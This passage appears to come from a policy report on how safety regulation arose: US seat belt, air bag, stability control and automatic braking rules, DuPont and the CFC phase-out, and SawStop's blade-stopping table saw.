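Lap belts became normal in American cars differently, with state laws coming first. In 1961 Wisconsin required them in the outer front seats of all new cars sold in the state, and New York required mountings so that owners could add their own. About half the states had such laws by 1964. American carmakers were fitting lap belts in the outer front seats of every new car by 1964 or 1965.

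Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the car industry for its lack of safety standards, came out in 1965. In September 1966 Congress passed the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act*, which gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars. The act required the government to issue the first standards by 31 January 1967 and to base them on "existing safety standards". New and revised standards were due a year later. With less than five months before the first deadline, the new safety agency, which later became NHTSA, could do little except codify existing standards.

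The belt rule appeared in the Federal Register (1967) on 3 February and applied to cars built from 1 January 1968. Officials explained what it required for each seat in three letters, each titled *FMVSS Interpretation* (FMVSS stands for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard). Haddon (1967), the head of the agency, told a belt makers' association that every seat needed either a lap belt or a lap and shoulder belt. Nield (1967) told the Texas Department of Public Safety that an ordinary four-door saloon with undivided seats needed six lap belts. The two outer front seats also needed shoulder belts if an occupant's head could hit the frame above the windscreen. O'Mahoney (1967) confirmed to Peugeot that lap belts were enough in the back, although the car had to have mountings there for owners who wanted to add shoulder belts.

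The first rule put front shoulder belts in most new cars, but it allowed the shoulder belt to be a separate strap with its own buckle. Lemelson-MIT says that a study of 28,000 accidents, which Volvo presented in 1967, helped inspire an American law requiring three-point belts in the front seats. The first rule cannot be that law, because it did not require three-point belts. Bringing them to most seats took several more rules over almost forty years.

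| Cars built from | Outer front seats | Outer rear seats | Middle rear seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1968 | Lap belt, plus a shoulder belt if the head could hit the windscreen frame | Lap belt | Lap belt |
| January 1972 | Lap and shoulder belts, separate or joined | Lap belt | Lap belt |
| September 1973 | Three-point belt | Lap belt | Lap belt |
| December 1989 | Three-point belt | Three-point belt | Lap belt |
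| September 2005 to September 2007 (phased in) | Three-point belt | Three-point belt | Three-point belt |

The table covers ordinary passenger cars; pickups and vans followed later. It leaves out automatic restraints, which carmakers could fit in the front instead of some of these belts from 1972. It also leaves out any middle front seat, because that seat never got the same protection. NHTSA excluded it when proposing the last of these rules, and according to Kahane's 2015 review, a lap belt there was still enough. Germany, by contrast, has required three-point belts in every seat of new cars since 2004.

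### Who deserves the credit?

State laws best explain the lap belt requirement of 1968. Samuel Dubbin (1996), then NHTSA's chief counsel, wrote that the first belt standard "was based on the laws of 32 states". The Society of Automotive Engineers supplied the technical starting points for the belts and their mountings. Nader's book came too late to explain why carmakers were already fitting lap belts in the front. Volvo's example is unlikely to explain the rule either, because in most seats a lap belt, the type Bohlin had set out to improve on, was enough to comply.

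Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* may well have helped the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act to pass in 1966, and the act created an agency that could keep revising its safety standards. That agency required three-point belts in front seats from September 1973, mainly because only about 15% to 25% of people who fastened the lap belt also fastened the separate shoulder belt. Volvo and the German carmakers had by then shown that a joined lap and shoulder belt was practical, which probably made the rule easier to write. But the three-point belt was not yet an industry norm in the United States. American carmakers had not adopted it on their own, and it spread there mainly because the law required it.

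Back seats came closer to the sequence of company practice, industry norm and then law. Volvo had three-point belts in the outer rear seats by 1971 (its press release says 1967), and Mercedes followed in 1974. In 1987, more than 90% of new American cars still had only lap belts there. Most had switched by the time the requirement took effect in December 1989, but this was so late that many carmakers may have been preparing for the rule. The middle rear seat is the best example of the sequence. Volvo and Saab fitted three-point belts there in 1994 models, popular cars such as the Ford Taurus and Toyota Camry had them by 1997, and most new cars did by 2001. Congress passed Anton's Law in December 2002, directing NHTSA to require them.

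Under the 1966 act, once a federal standard was in force, no state could keep a different one for the same aspect of a car's performance, except for vehicles it bought for its own use. This rule, called preemption, meant that a state could no longer force carmakers to go further, as Wisconsin had with lap belts. But meeting a federal standard did not protect a company from liability under common law, so an injured person could still argue in court that the whole industry was too slack, as Learned Hand had about the tugs.

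### Getting people to wear them

Every new car in the United States had three-point belts in the front from the 1974 model year, but for years most drivers didn't wear them. In NHTSA's survey of 19 cities, 19% of drivers wore belts in 1976 and only 11% in 1982.

The government had already tried to enforce seat belt use through the car itself. From September 1973, new cars needed an interlock that kept them from starting until the people in the outer front seats had buckled up. Congress ordered the requirement removed, and in October 1974 NHTSA replaced it with a short warning light and sound. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) extended belt warnings to the rear seats.

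Laws requiring people to wear belts worked much better. New York's, the first in the country, took effect in December 1984, and 28 more states had followed by 1987. Drivers' belt use in the 19 cities rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987. Belt use kept rising as states ran publicity campaigns and let police stop drivers just for being unbelted. A national survey that also counted front passengers found that 58% wore belts in 1994 and 86% in 2012. The later gains had several causes, but the mid-1980s jump followed the laws so closely that they must explain much of it.

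Germany's experience suggests that a law also needs a penalty. The country required belts in new cars from 1974 and told people to wear them from 1976, but did not introduce fines until August 1984. DPMA reports that belt use then rose from about 60% to over 90%.

### Counting the lives saved

NHTSA estimates that seat belts saved 329,715 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). That is more than half of the 613,501 lives the agency attributes to all the car safety technologies it studied. The estimate works backwards from the number of people who died. If belts reduce deaths by 45%, for example, 55 deaths among belted people imply that 100 would have died without belts, so belts saved 45. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2014 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2015) estimates that belts saved 12,802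 lives that year, and that another 2,814 people would have lived if everyone had worn one.

Volvo's figure is much larger and less precise. In a 2009 press release, the company claimed that the three-point belt had saved more than a million lives worldwide, but acknowledged that no coordinated global statistics exist. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office, also citing Volvo's calculations, puts the number in the hundreds of thousands. A worldwide total above a million is believable given NHTSA's estimate for the United States alone, although that estimate includes people saved by plain lap belts and Volvo's covers only three-point belts. Volvo's figure also includes people saved by belts that carmakers fitted and drivers wore only because the law required it, so it doesn't show how many lives were saved by Volvo's decision to share the design.

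## Air bags, stability control and automatic braking

The agency codified state lap belt laws in 1967, but most drivers did not fasten their belts. In 1969 it proposed that every new car should protect the people in front without their having to do anything. No carmaker then sold a car that could do this. The air bag became the best-known way to comply, and the fight over it lasted more than twenty years. The agency, by then called NHTSA, later required stability control and automatic braking, but only after carmakers had begun to sell them.

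### Air bags

An air bag inflates within a few hundredths of a second when sensors detect a crash. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of the device, dates the first patent application for an air bag in a car to 1952. Ford and General Motors helped develop the air bag, and General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with air bags in the mid-1970s. But both companies came to oppose any rule requiring automatic protection. Opponents of such a rule wanted laws requiring people to wear the seat belts they already had.

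This was a technology-forcing rule, and its deadline was repeatedly postponed. In 1972 a federal appeals court agreed that the government could demand more than industry was selling, but sent the rule back because the agency had not described its crash-test dummy precisely enough for tests to give consistent results. A transport secretary suspended the requirement in 1976, and his successor revived it in 1977, starting with 1982 models. In 1981 the Reagan administration, which had promised to relieve carmakers of regulation, cancelled it.

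The 1977 rule was a performance standard. Most carmakers planned to meet it with automatic belts, which wrap around a person when the door closes, but with an ordinary release buckle. According to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a history of NHTSA by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, the agency then gave up on the rule because it reasoned that drivers who had hated the ignition interlock would unbuckle the automatic belts, so the rule might not make anyone safer.

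Car insurers, the kind of business ally that Wansley suggests recruiting, sued to get the rule back, led by State Farm. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. It reasoned that even if drivers would unbuckle automatic belts, NHTSA could have required air bags, which nobody has to fasten, and had not explained why it ignored that option. The justices told NHTSA to reconsider and give reasons, but did not order it to require air bags. The decision made existing safety rules harder to abolish, because an agency now had to justify cancelling a rule much as it would justify making one.

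In 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered automatic protection in all new cars by September 1989. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate laws on wearing seat belts. Carmakers lobbied for such laws, which helps explain why so many states passed them in the mid-1980s, but too few of the laws met Dole's conditions.

Chrysler began making air bags standard for drivers in 1988, and by the early 1990s, according to Albaum, they had strong sales appeal. Customers thought air bags were safer than automatic belts and chose them when they could. In 1991 Congress required air bags specifically, replacing a performance standard with a design standard.

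Both the law and the market contributed to this result. Without Dole's rule, carmakers could have gone on fitting ordinary belts, and customers would have had few air bags to choose from. If customers had not chosen air bags, carmakers might have met the rule by fitting automatic belts in most cars. Air bags then spread in Canada, Australia and much of Europe because people there had heard how well they worked in the United States. Albaum was an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for air bags, and an insurers' institute supported his study, but he gives the market more credit than one might expect from a campaigner.

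Passenger-side air bags also injured and sometimes killed children and small adults. The federal test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, which encouraged carmakers to fit fast, powerful bags. Carmakers, insurers and safety groups later worked together on gentler bags and urged parents to put children in the back seat.

### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control helps a driver who is about to lose control in a bend or a sudden swerve. Sensors measure the car's speed, the angle of the steering wheel, the sideways acceleration and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is rotating about a vertical axis. A computer uses the speed and the sideways acceleration to work out what the yaw rate should be:

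radius of the curve = speed² ÷ sideways acceleration

correct yaw rate = speed ÷ radius of the curve

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared is following a curve with a radius of 400 ÷ 4, or 100 metres, and should be rotating at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second. If it is rotating much faster, its rear wheels are sliding and it is about to spin. Its front wheels are sliding if it is rotating more slowly than it should for the steering angle, and it will run wide of the turn.

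Stability control corrects the car's direction by braking one wheel. In a left-hand bend it brakes the right front wheel to stop a spin, or the left rear wheel to stop the car running wide. It can also cut engine power. It cannot give the tyres more grip, and it does little for a driver who has fallen asleep.

Mercedes-Benz and BMW introduced electronic stability control in the United States in 1997 on some of their luxury models. Mercedes had made it standard on all but one of its models by 2000, and BMW on all of its models by 2001. Researchers could therefore study its effect in real crashes well before anyone wrote a rule requiring it.

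Dang (2007), in *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems*, compared cars that had the system with similar cars that did not, using national records of fatal crashes from 1997 to 2004 and police reports from seven states. Because one group of cars may have been on the road more, Dang compared the number of single-vehicle crashes in each group with the number of crashes that the system could hardly have prevented, such as those in which the car was parked or another vehicle hit it from behind. If the system works, cars that have it should have fewer single-vehicle crashes relative to these other crashes.

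NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the rule requiring stability control, gives the figures from a draft of Dang's study.

| | Fatal single-vehicle crashes | Comparison crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without the system | 223 | 166 | 1.34 |
| Cars with the system | 157 | 181 | 0.87 |
| SUVs without the system | 197 | 153 | 1.29 |
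| SUVs with the system | 47 | 109 | 0.43 |

The ratio is 35% lower for cars with the system and 67% lower for SUVs. In the final study, the reductions were 36% for cars and 63% for SUVs and other light trucks. These samples are small, and many of the vehicles were luxury models, whose owners may drive differently from other people. By 2011, NHTSA had revised the estimates to 55% for cars and 50% for light trucks and vans, so the early data did not reliably show which type of vehicle benefited more. The effect on all fatal crashes was smaller, because many involve no loss of control. Dang estimated a reduction of 14% for cars, which could have been chance, and 28% for light trucks.

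Other studies also found a benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, found a 56% reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes. Researchers at the University of Michigan found reductions of 31% for cars and 50% for SUVs, and the benefit remained when they looked only at vehicles up to three years old. In an experiment at the University of Iowa, 120 people drove a simulator through emergencies such as a car backing into their path. They lost control in 50 of 179 runs without stability control and in 6 of 179 with it.

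Carmakers had fitted stability control to about 29% of 2006 models when NHTSA issued its rule in April 2007, and they planned to reach 71% by the 2011 model year. The rule required 55% of each large manufacturer's new vehicles to have the system in the year starting September 2008, 75% the next year, 95% the year after that, and all of them from September 2011. The system cost $111 per vehicle, plus $368 if the vehicle lacked antilock brakes. NHTSA predicted that stability control would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it, and attributed 1,547 to 2,534 of those lives to the rule.

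Even the smaller figure is probably too high. Mashaw and Harfst point out that it was calculated as if carmakers would have stopped at 71% forever. Ford had already said it would fit the system to all its vehicles, and any company that left out a cheap and proven device would have risked lawsuits. They estimate from the sales trend that the industry would have reached 100% between 2012 and 2015 without the rule. If so, the rule saved lives only in vehicles that would otherwise have been built without the system in those few years. That is still a real benefit, since those vehicles stay on the road for a long time. NHTSA estimates that stability control saved more than 7,000 lives from 2011 to 2015, but this includes lives saved in vehicles whose makers fitted it voluntarily.

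NHTSA borrowed heavily from industry for the rule, taking its definition of stability control from the Society of Automotive Engineers and basing the performance test on 2006 models. In the test, a machine jerks the steering wheel of a car coasting at 50 mph and then straightens the wheel. One second later, the car's yaw rate must be no more than 35% of its peak. About 98% of existing systems already met the technical standards. Claybrook (2007) complained in *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* that the rule required less advanced systems than carmakers were already installing and made carmakers less likely to keep selling the better ones.

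### Crash-test ratings

Safety ratings can change car design without a rule. NHTSA gave up on a rollover standard in 1994 and decided instead to tell buyers how easily each model tipped over. Congress first barred it from spending money on this, then in 2000 ordered it to develop a rollover test for consumers. After the ratings began in 2001, carmakers set the wheels of many new SUVs further apart, and NHTSA reports that rollovers became less common. It credits the ratings, but carmakers also had reason to act because the public had learned in 2000 of a series of deadly rollovers in Ford Explorers with faulty Firestone tyres.

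IIHS publishes its own ratings. The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions* argues that IIHS tests turned safety from a burden into a competitive advantage, and proposes a similar body for AI and other new technologies. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* takes the less hopeful view that car buyers mostly care about price and styling. But a carmaker may work for a good score even if few buyers look it up, because competitors can use a bad one in their advertising.

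A rating body can also raise its standards faster than a regulator can. IIHS first tested automatic braking at 12 and 25 mph. It added a pedestrian test in 2019, later extended it to night-time, and in 2024 replaced the original vehicle test with one at higher speeds that includes a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. But carmakers don't have to pass these tests to sell a car, so the tests do little for the occupants of a badly rated car or for pedestrians in its path.

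### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Although no law required it, IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 carmakers in 2016 to promise it on at least 95% of their light vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded, and 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 kept the promise.

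The promise required only modest braking performance. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that braked from 25 to 15 mph and then hit the vehicle in front would therefore qualify. Many current systems do much better than the carmakers promised.

In 2021 Congress told the transport department to set a minimum standard for automatic braking. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the rule that NHTSA issued in 2024. By September 2029, most new cars and light trucks must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a crash with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. According to GAO, the congressional watchdog, NHTSA expected the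 rule to prevent 362 deaths and to prevent or reduce the severity of more than 24,000 injuries.

The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it said it supported automatic braking but that the requirement to avoid all contact was "practically impossible with available technology". It also warned of unsafe side effects and preferred the European standard, which lets a system reduce the severity of a crash if it cannot prevent it. Only one vehicle in NHTSA's own tests had met the stopping requirements. That result shows they were not strictly impossible to meet, but it is weak evidence that every carmaker could meet them on every model.

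The court put the case on hold in February 2025 so that the new Trump administration could review the rule. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published on 24 November 2026, announced a proposal to move the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The agency is also asking for evidence on whether the rule is practicable and how often cars would brake for no reason.

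NHTSA attributes the delay to technology that "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. But carmakers also had less reason to hurry once the rule was under review, much as Puller's firms may hold back research when they expect a regulator to relax a standard. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, and found it especially confusing because the government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which use automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

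### From forcing technology to codifying it

The three devices reached the regulator at very different stages.

| | Air bags | Stability control | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposed rule | 1969 | 2006 | 2023 |
| New cars that had it at the time | None | About 29% | Nearly all, but often below the proposed standard |
| Date for all new cars | 1998 models | September 2011 | September 2029 for most makers, or 2031 if NHTSA adopts its proposal |
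| Carmakers' reaction | Lawsuits and lobbying | Mostly support | Lawsuit |

Mashaw and Harfst argue that NHTSA changed its approach between air bags and stability control. Until 1974 it mostly wrote rules that pushed carmakers to develop technology they did not want to sell. After defeats in court and in Congress, it turned to recalling defective cars and made few important rules for years. When Congress pressed it to act again, it issued eight major rules between 2003 and 2013, all largely requiring technology that manufacturers already used, had promised to use or could easily adopt.

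The history of truck brakes explains the caution. In the early 1970s NHTSA wanted heavy trucks to stop from 60 mph in about 217 feet without locking their wheels, which would have required antilock brakes. It had relaxed the distance to 293 feet by 1976, but manufacturers sued anyway. In 1978 an appeals court ruled that the agency needed better evidence from trucks already using the brakes. American manufacturers then stopped developing them. One supplier's output fell from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984, so the agency could no longer get the evidence the court had asked for from American trucks. The evidence came from Europe and Australia, where sales had continued. NHTSA required antilock brakes in 1995, and in 2009 it set a stopping distance close to the one it had sought almost forty years earlier.

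A regulator can avoid this problem by waiting until the device is on the market. Carmakers have little reason to sue over a device they already sell, and a court is unlikely to call it impracticable. The regulator can also measure what the device does in real crashes, as it did with stability control. Because new safety features usually appear first in expensive cars, a rule can still bring them sooner to buyers of cheap ones.

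The approach also has drawbacks. People die while the regulator waits, and Mashaw and Harfst think that deferring to the industry's timetable on air bags may well have caused deaths. The resulting rules may also require little that automakers would not have done anyway. NHTSA valued the benefits of its eight major rules at $11 billion to $19 billion a year, more than half of it from stability control, but Mashaw and Harfst think these figures are grossly inflated for the same reason as the stability control estimate.

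The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) defends waiting to regulate, arguing that a good safety standard needs a fairly mature technology whose performance engineers can measure, and that a premature standard can block something better. For example, American rules written for side mirrors have kept out the cameras and screens that Europeans can buy instead. In the meantime, the government can make companies recall dangerous products. But recalls may be weak protection, since Mashaw and Harfst find no demonstrable effect of recalls on overall road safety. Recalls are also much less useful for getting carmakers to add a device that none has developed than for fixing defects in cars people have already bought.

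If NHTSA had only codified the 2016 promise on automatic braking, carmakers would probably not have sued, but the rule would have changed very little because they were already keeping the promise. NHTSA instead asked for much more, which carmakers challenged in court, and most of them may not have to comply until 2031.

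## Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals

The rules on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) took a useful product off the market, unlike car safety rules, which added devices to one. DuPont, the American company that sold the most CFCs, ended up supporting the rules. It had no finished substitute for the main uses when it changed its position, and it developed its substitutes largely because it expected regulation. These facts weaken the common explanation that DuPont was trying to raise its rivals' costs.

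CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers first used them in refrigerators, around 1930, to replace coolants that were poisonous or caught fire. Later they used CFCs to propel aerosol sprays, make plastic foam and clean electronic parts. CFCs are so stable that they survive until they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then turns ozone (O₃) into ordinary oxygen (O₂) in two steps:

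Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to attack more ozone, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published the theory in 1974.

### The aerosol ban

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy that DuPont officials helped with. DuPont asked governments to wait two or three years for better evidence and warned that 200,000 American jobs depended on CFCs. But in a June 1975 newspaper advertisement, it also promised to stop making any CFC that reputable evidence showed to be a health hazard. *Du Pont*, a hostile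 case study, quotes this promise alongside the company's later denials.

Makers of aerosol sprays were the first to replace CFCs. In 1975 SC Johnson, a household products company, gave up CFCs and advertised against sprays that contained them. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost every American company had switched by the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. This roughly follows the sequence from company practice to industry norm to law, although from 1975 Oregon's ban on CFC sprays and talk of federal restrictions also put pressure on companies. Switching was easy because pump sprays and other propellants were cheap, but refrigerator makers had no such alternative.

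The ban was costly for DuPont. Most European governments refused to adopt similar bans, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost 20% of the global market. These producers had more factories than they needed, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices did not rise for over a decade.

### Research stops and starts

DuPont began looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, estimates that the company spent about $70 million on the search in the second half of the decade, though other estimates are far lower. By 1980 DuPont had found several candidates, but manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs.

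That year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped found a trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to fight the proposal. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little interest in new limits, and scientists soon cut their forecasts of ozone loss to 2–4%. Manufacturers dropped their research on substitutes around 1981 because customers would not pay more for substitutes while they could still buy CFCs.

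In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and researchers disagreed about its cause. CFC production was also growing again. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began modelling how further growth would affect the ozone layer, and they found significant losses in almost every case.

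In a statement that September, DuPont supported a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate danger from current emissions, but said nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. DuPont said better substitutes were not on sale because neither the market nor government policy had given companies enough incentive to develop them. With the right incentives, it said, they could be available in volume in about five years. This estimate made it much harder for the industry to argue that it could not do without CFCs.

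Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a treaty to halve CFC production by 1998. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so producers could not escape the limits simply by moving to one. DuPont supported the treaty but wanted 20 to 30 years to move to substitutes, while the EPA wanted to phase out CFCs within ten.

On 22 February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reports that DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify "dramatic CFC emission reductions", and that on 24 March the company announced it would stop making CFCs altogether. Between those dates, an international panel whose only industry member was McFarland had reported that ozone over populated parts of the northern hemisphere had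 already declined by as much as 3% since 1969. DuPont was then selling $600 million of CFCs a year, about a quarter of the world's supply.

After that, the company repeatedly announced deadlines earlier than the law required.

| Announced | By | Deadline in rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Halve production by 1998 |
| March 1988 | DuPont | End production by about 2000 |
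| June 1990 | Treaty revision in London | End production by 2000 |
| October 1991 | DuPont | End production by 1996 |
| 1992 | US government and treaty revision in Copenhagen | End production by the end of 1995 |
| March 1993 | DuPont | End production by the end of 1994 |

DuPont did not keep to the last of these dates. Roberts (1994) reports in *Du Pont to Continue Output of CFCs Until End of 1995* that the Clinton administration asked the company to keep producing CFCs for another year.

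### Why DuPont changed its position

There is good evidence that DuPont expected to profit. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the most common CFCs as barely profitable by the 1980s. The substitutes would be harder to make, so fewer companies would compete, and DuPont could expect to charge 5 to 10 times as much. In 1987 an EPA team estimated a lower price, 3 to 5 times the CFC price of $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Customers could afford either price, because the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont also had the largest research budget for substitutes, at over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Puller quotes Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN's environment programme, as saying that the treaty negotiations were about "who was going to gain an edge over who".

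But DuPont had no finished substitute to hold back. In March 1988, its main candidate for refrigerators, 134a, still needed at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. A promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Other large producers, such as Allied-Signal in the United States and ICI in Britain, were also developing substitutes, and the industry shared the work of testing them for toxicity. Small producers that could not afford the research, especially those in developing countries, had the most to lose.

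The treaty could also enrich producers that had no substitute. If governments limit the supply of CFCs, every producer can charge more, as in a cartel. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* (1988) reports an EPA forecast that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion from these higher prices. It also quotes an analyst as saying that DuPont's CFC profits had risen by 50% in 1987. No treaty limit was in force yet, so something else must explain at least part of that rise. Congress later took back some of the gain with a special tax.

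The original 17-year patents on CFCs must have run out by about 1950, because CFCs went on sale around 1930. These dates do not fit the popular theory, which company officials denied, that DuPont wanted CFCs banned because its patents were about to expire.

Fear of US-only rules best explains why DuPont changed sides in 1986. The hope of profit does not explain the timing, because DuPont already had weak CFC profits and a list of possible substitutes in 1980, when it fought the EPA's proposal. By 1986 regulation had become much more likely. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Steed and the head of the Alliance thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont had seen from the aerosol ban what happened when the United States regulated alone. In its 1986 statement, the company therefore asked for a global agreement and for American rules consistent with it, and its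 support for the treaty depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage. DuPont may also have feared lawsuits, but Maxwell and Briscoe do not list liability among its reasons.

DuPont said it had followed the science. That explanation is weak for 1986, when the company said that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone, but much stronger for March 1988, when it reversed the position in its chairman's letter within days of the panel's report. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Perhaps nobody needed to, because the company had been preparing to leave the CFC business for almost two years. The report also made stricter laws more likely, and Congress was already considering bills that went further than the treaty. The new evidence probably determined the timing of DuPont's announcement, but the company was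 ready to make it because it expected regulation.

### Did regulation produce the substitutes?

If substitutes were ready before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, the treaty wrote into law a change that industry had already made possible. Dugoua (2023) tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. Chemists had known of these compounds for decades, but companies still had to learn how to make them cheaply, check that they were safe and redesign equipment to use them.

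Dugoua compared the substitutes with industrial air pollutants unrelated to ozone, such as benzene, because research on chemicals might have grown in those years anyway. Relative to that group, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by 400% after the treaty and articles by 500%. A stricter method, which weighted the pollutants to match the substitutes' record before the treaty as closely as possible, gave smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

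Dugoua also looked for signs that companies had been hiding finished inventions. If they had, they would probably have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed, before a competitor could. Instead, patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Pressure from shoppers doesn't seem to explain the increase either, because patents rose about as much for substitutes that were not used in consumer appliances.

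The comparison cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of other ozone news. The 1988 panel report and DuPont's announcement also gave companies reasons to work on CFC substitutes but not on benzene, and DuPont had revived its research in 1986, before the treaty existed. Even so, the results are consistent with companies responding first to the threat of limits, then to the limits themselves and the likelihood of stricter ones, and are hard to reconcile with the claim that industry had substitutes all along.

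The substitutes in turn made it easier for governments to tighten the treaty. The 1987 target was modest enough for producers to think they could meet it, partly by recycling CFCs and using them more carefully. As research made deeper cuts look affordable, governments agreed to a complete phase-out. Companies' choice of substitutes also affected what governments asked for. DuPont invested in both HCFCs, which resemble CFCs but do less damage to ozone, and HFCs, which contain no chlorine. ICI concentrated on HFCs. Falkner argues that this difference helps explain why most European governments came to favour an early end to HCFCs while the United States was more reluctant.

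The treaty limited CFCs without saying what should replace them, so DuPont's customers did not have to buy its substitutes. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to make boards that needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Andersen and colleagues estimate that HFCs and similar chemicals eventually replaced ozone-depleting substances in only 15% of their uses. In the rest, users changed to a different technology, prevented leaks or did without. A rule requiring DuPont's chemicals would have made the company richer and kept out many of these alternatives.

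### The ozone layer and the climate

Andersen and colleagues reported that by 2017 the world had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls, and that the amount of these substances in the atmosphere had peaked and begun to fall. They expected ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine to return to pre-1980 levels around the middle of the century, and the ozone layer to recover by its end if countries kept to the treaty.

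Some of the early substitutes soon needed rules too. HCFCs still destroy some ozone, and by 1988 scientists were warning that HCFC-22, the most widely used, might prove unacceptable, but producers expanded its output anyway. The Multinational Monitor (1990) complained that the industry had renamed such chemicals to make them sound safer, and HCFC-22 had previously been sold as CFC-22. Congress passed limits on HCFCs in 1990 over DuPont's objections, and the treaty added limits in 1992.

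HFCs do almost no harm to ozone, but they trap heat. A kilogram of HFC-134a, which carmakers adopted for air conditioning, warms the climate far more than a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Replacing CFCs still helped the climate, because they are powerful greenhouse gases too, but growing use of HFCs threatened to undo part of that benefit. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs. By then DuPont, which had made both chemicals, had backed a phase-out of HFCs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* dates this to about twenty years after the company did the same for CFCs, and quotes a DuPont manager who said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

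## The table saw that stops on contact

In 2004 the American company SawStop began selling table saws that stop the blade when it touches skin, but other manufacturers did not follow. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) twice proposed a rule to require this protection on every new table saw, and abandoned the effort in 2025. A manufacturer that wanted to match SawStop had to license its patents or design around them, whereas DuPont's customers could often do without its substitutes for CFCs.

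### How the saw works

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a table, and the user pushes wood into the blade by hand. SawStop's saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly affects the signal, but a human body can store electric charge, so touching the blade changes the signal. The saw then releases a brake that stops the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table.

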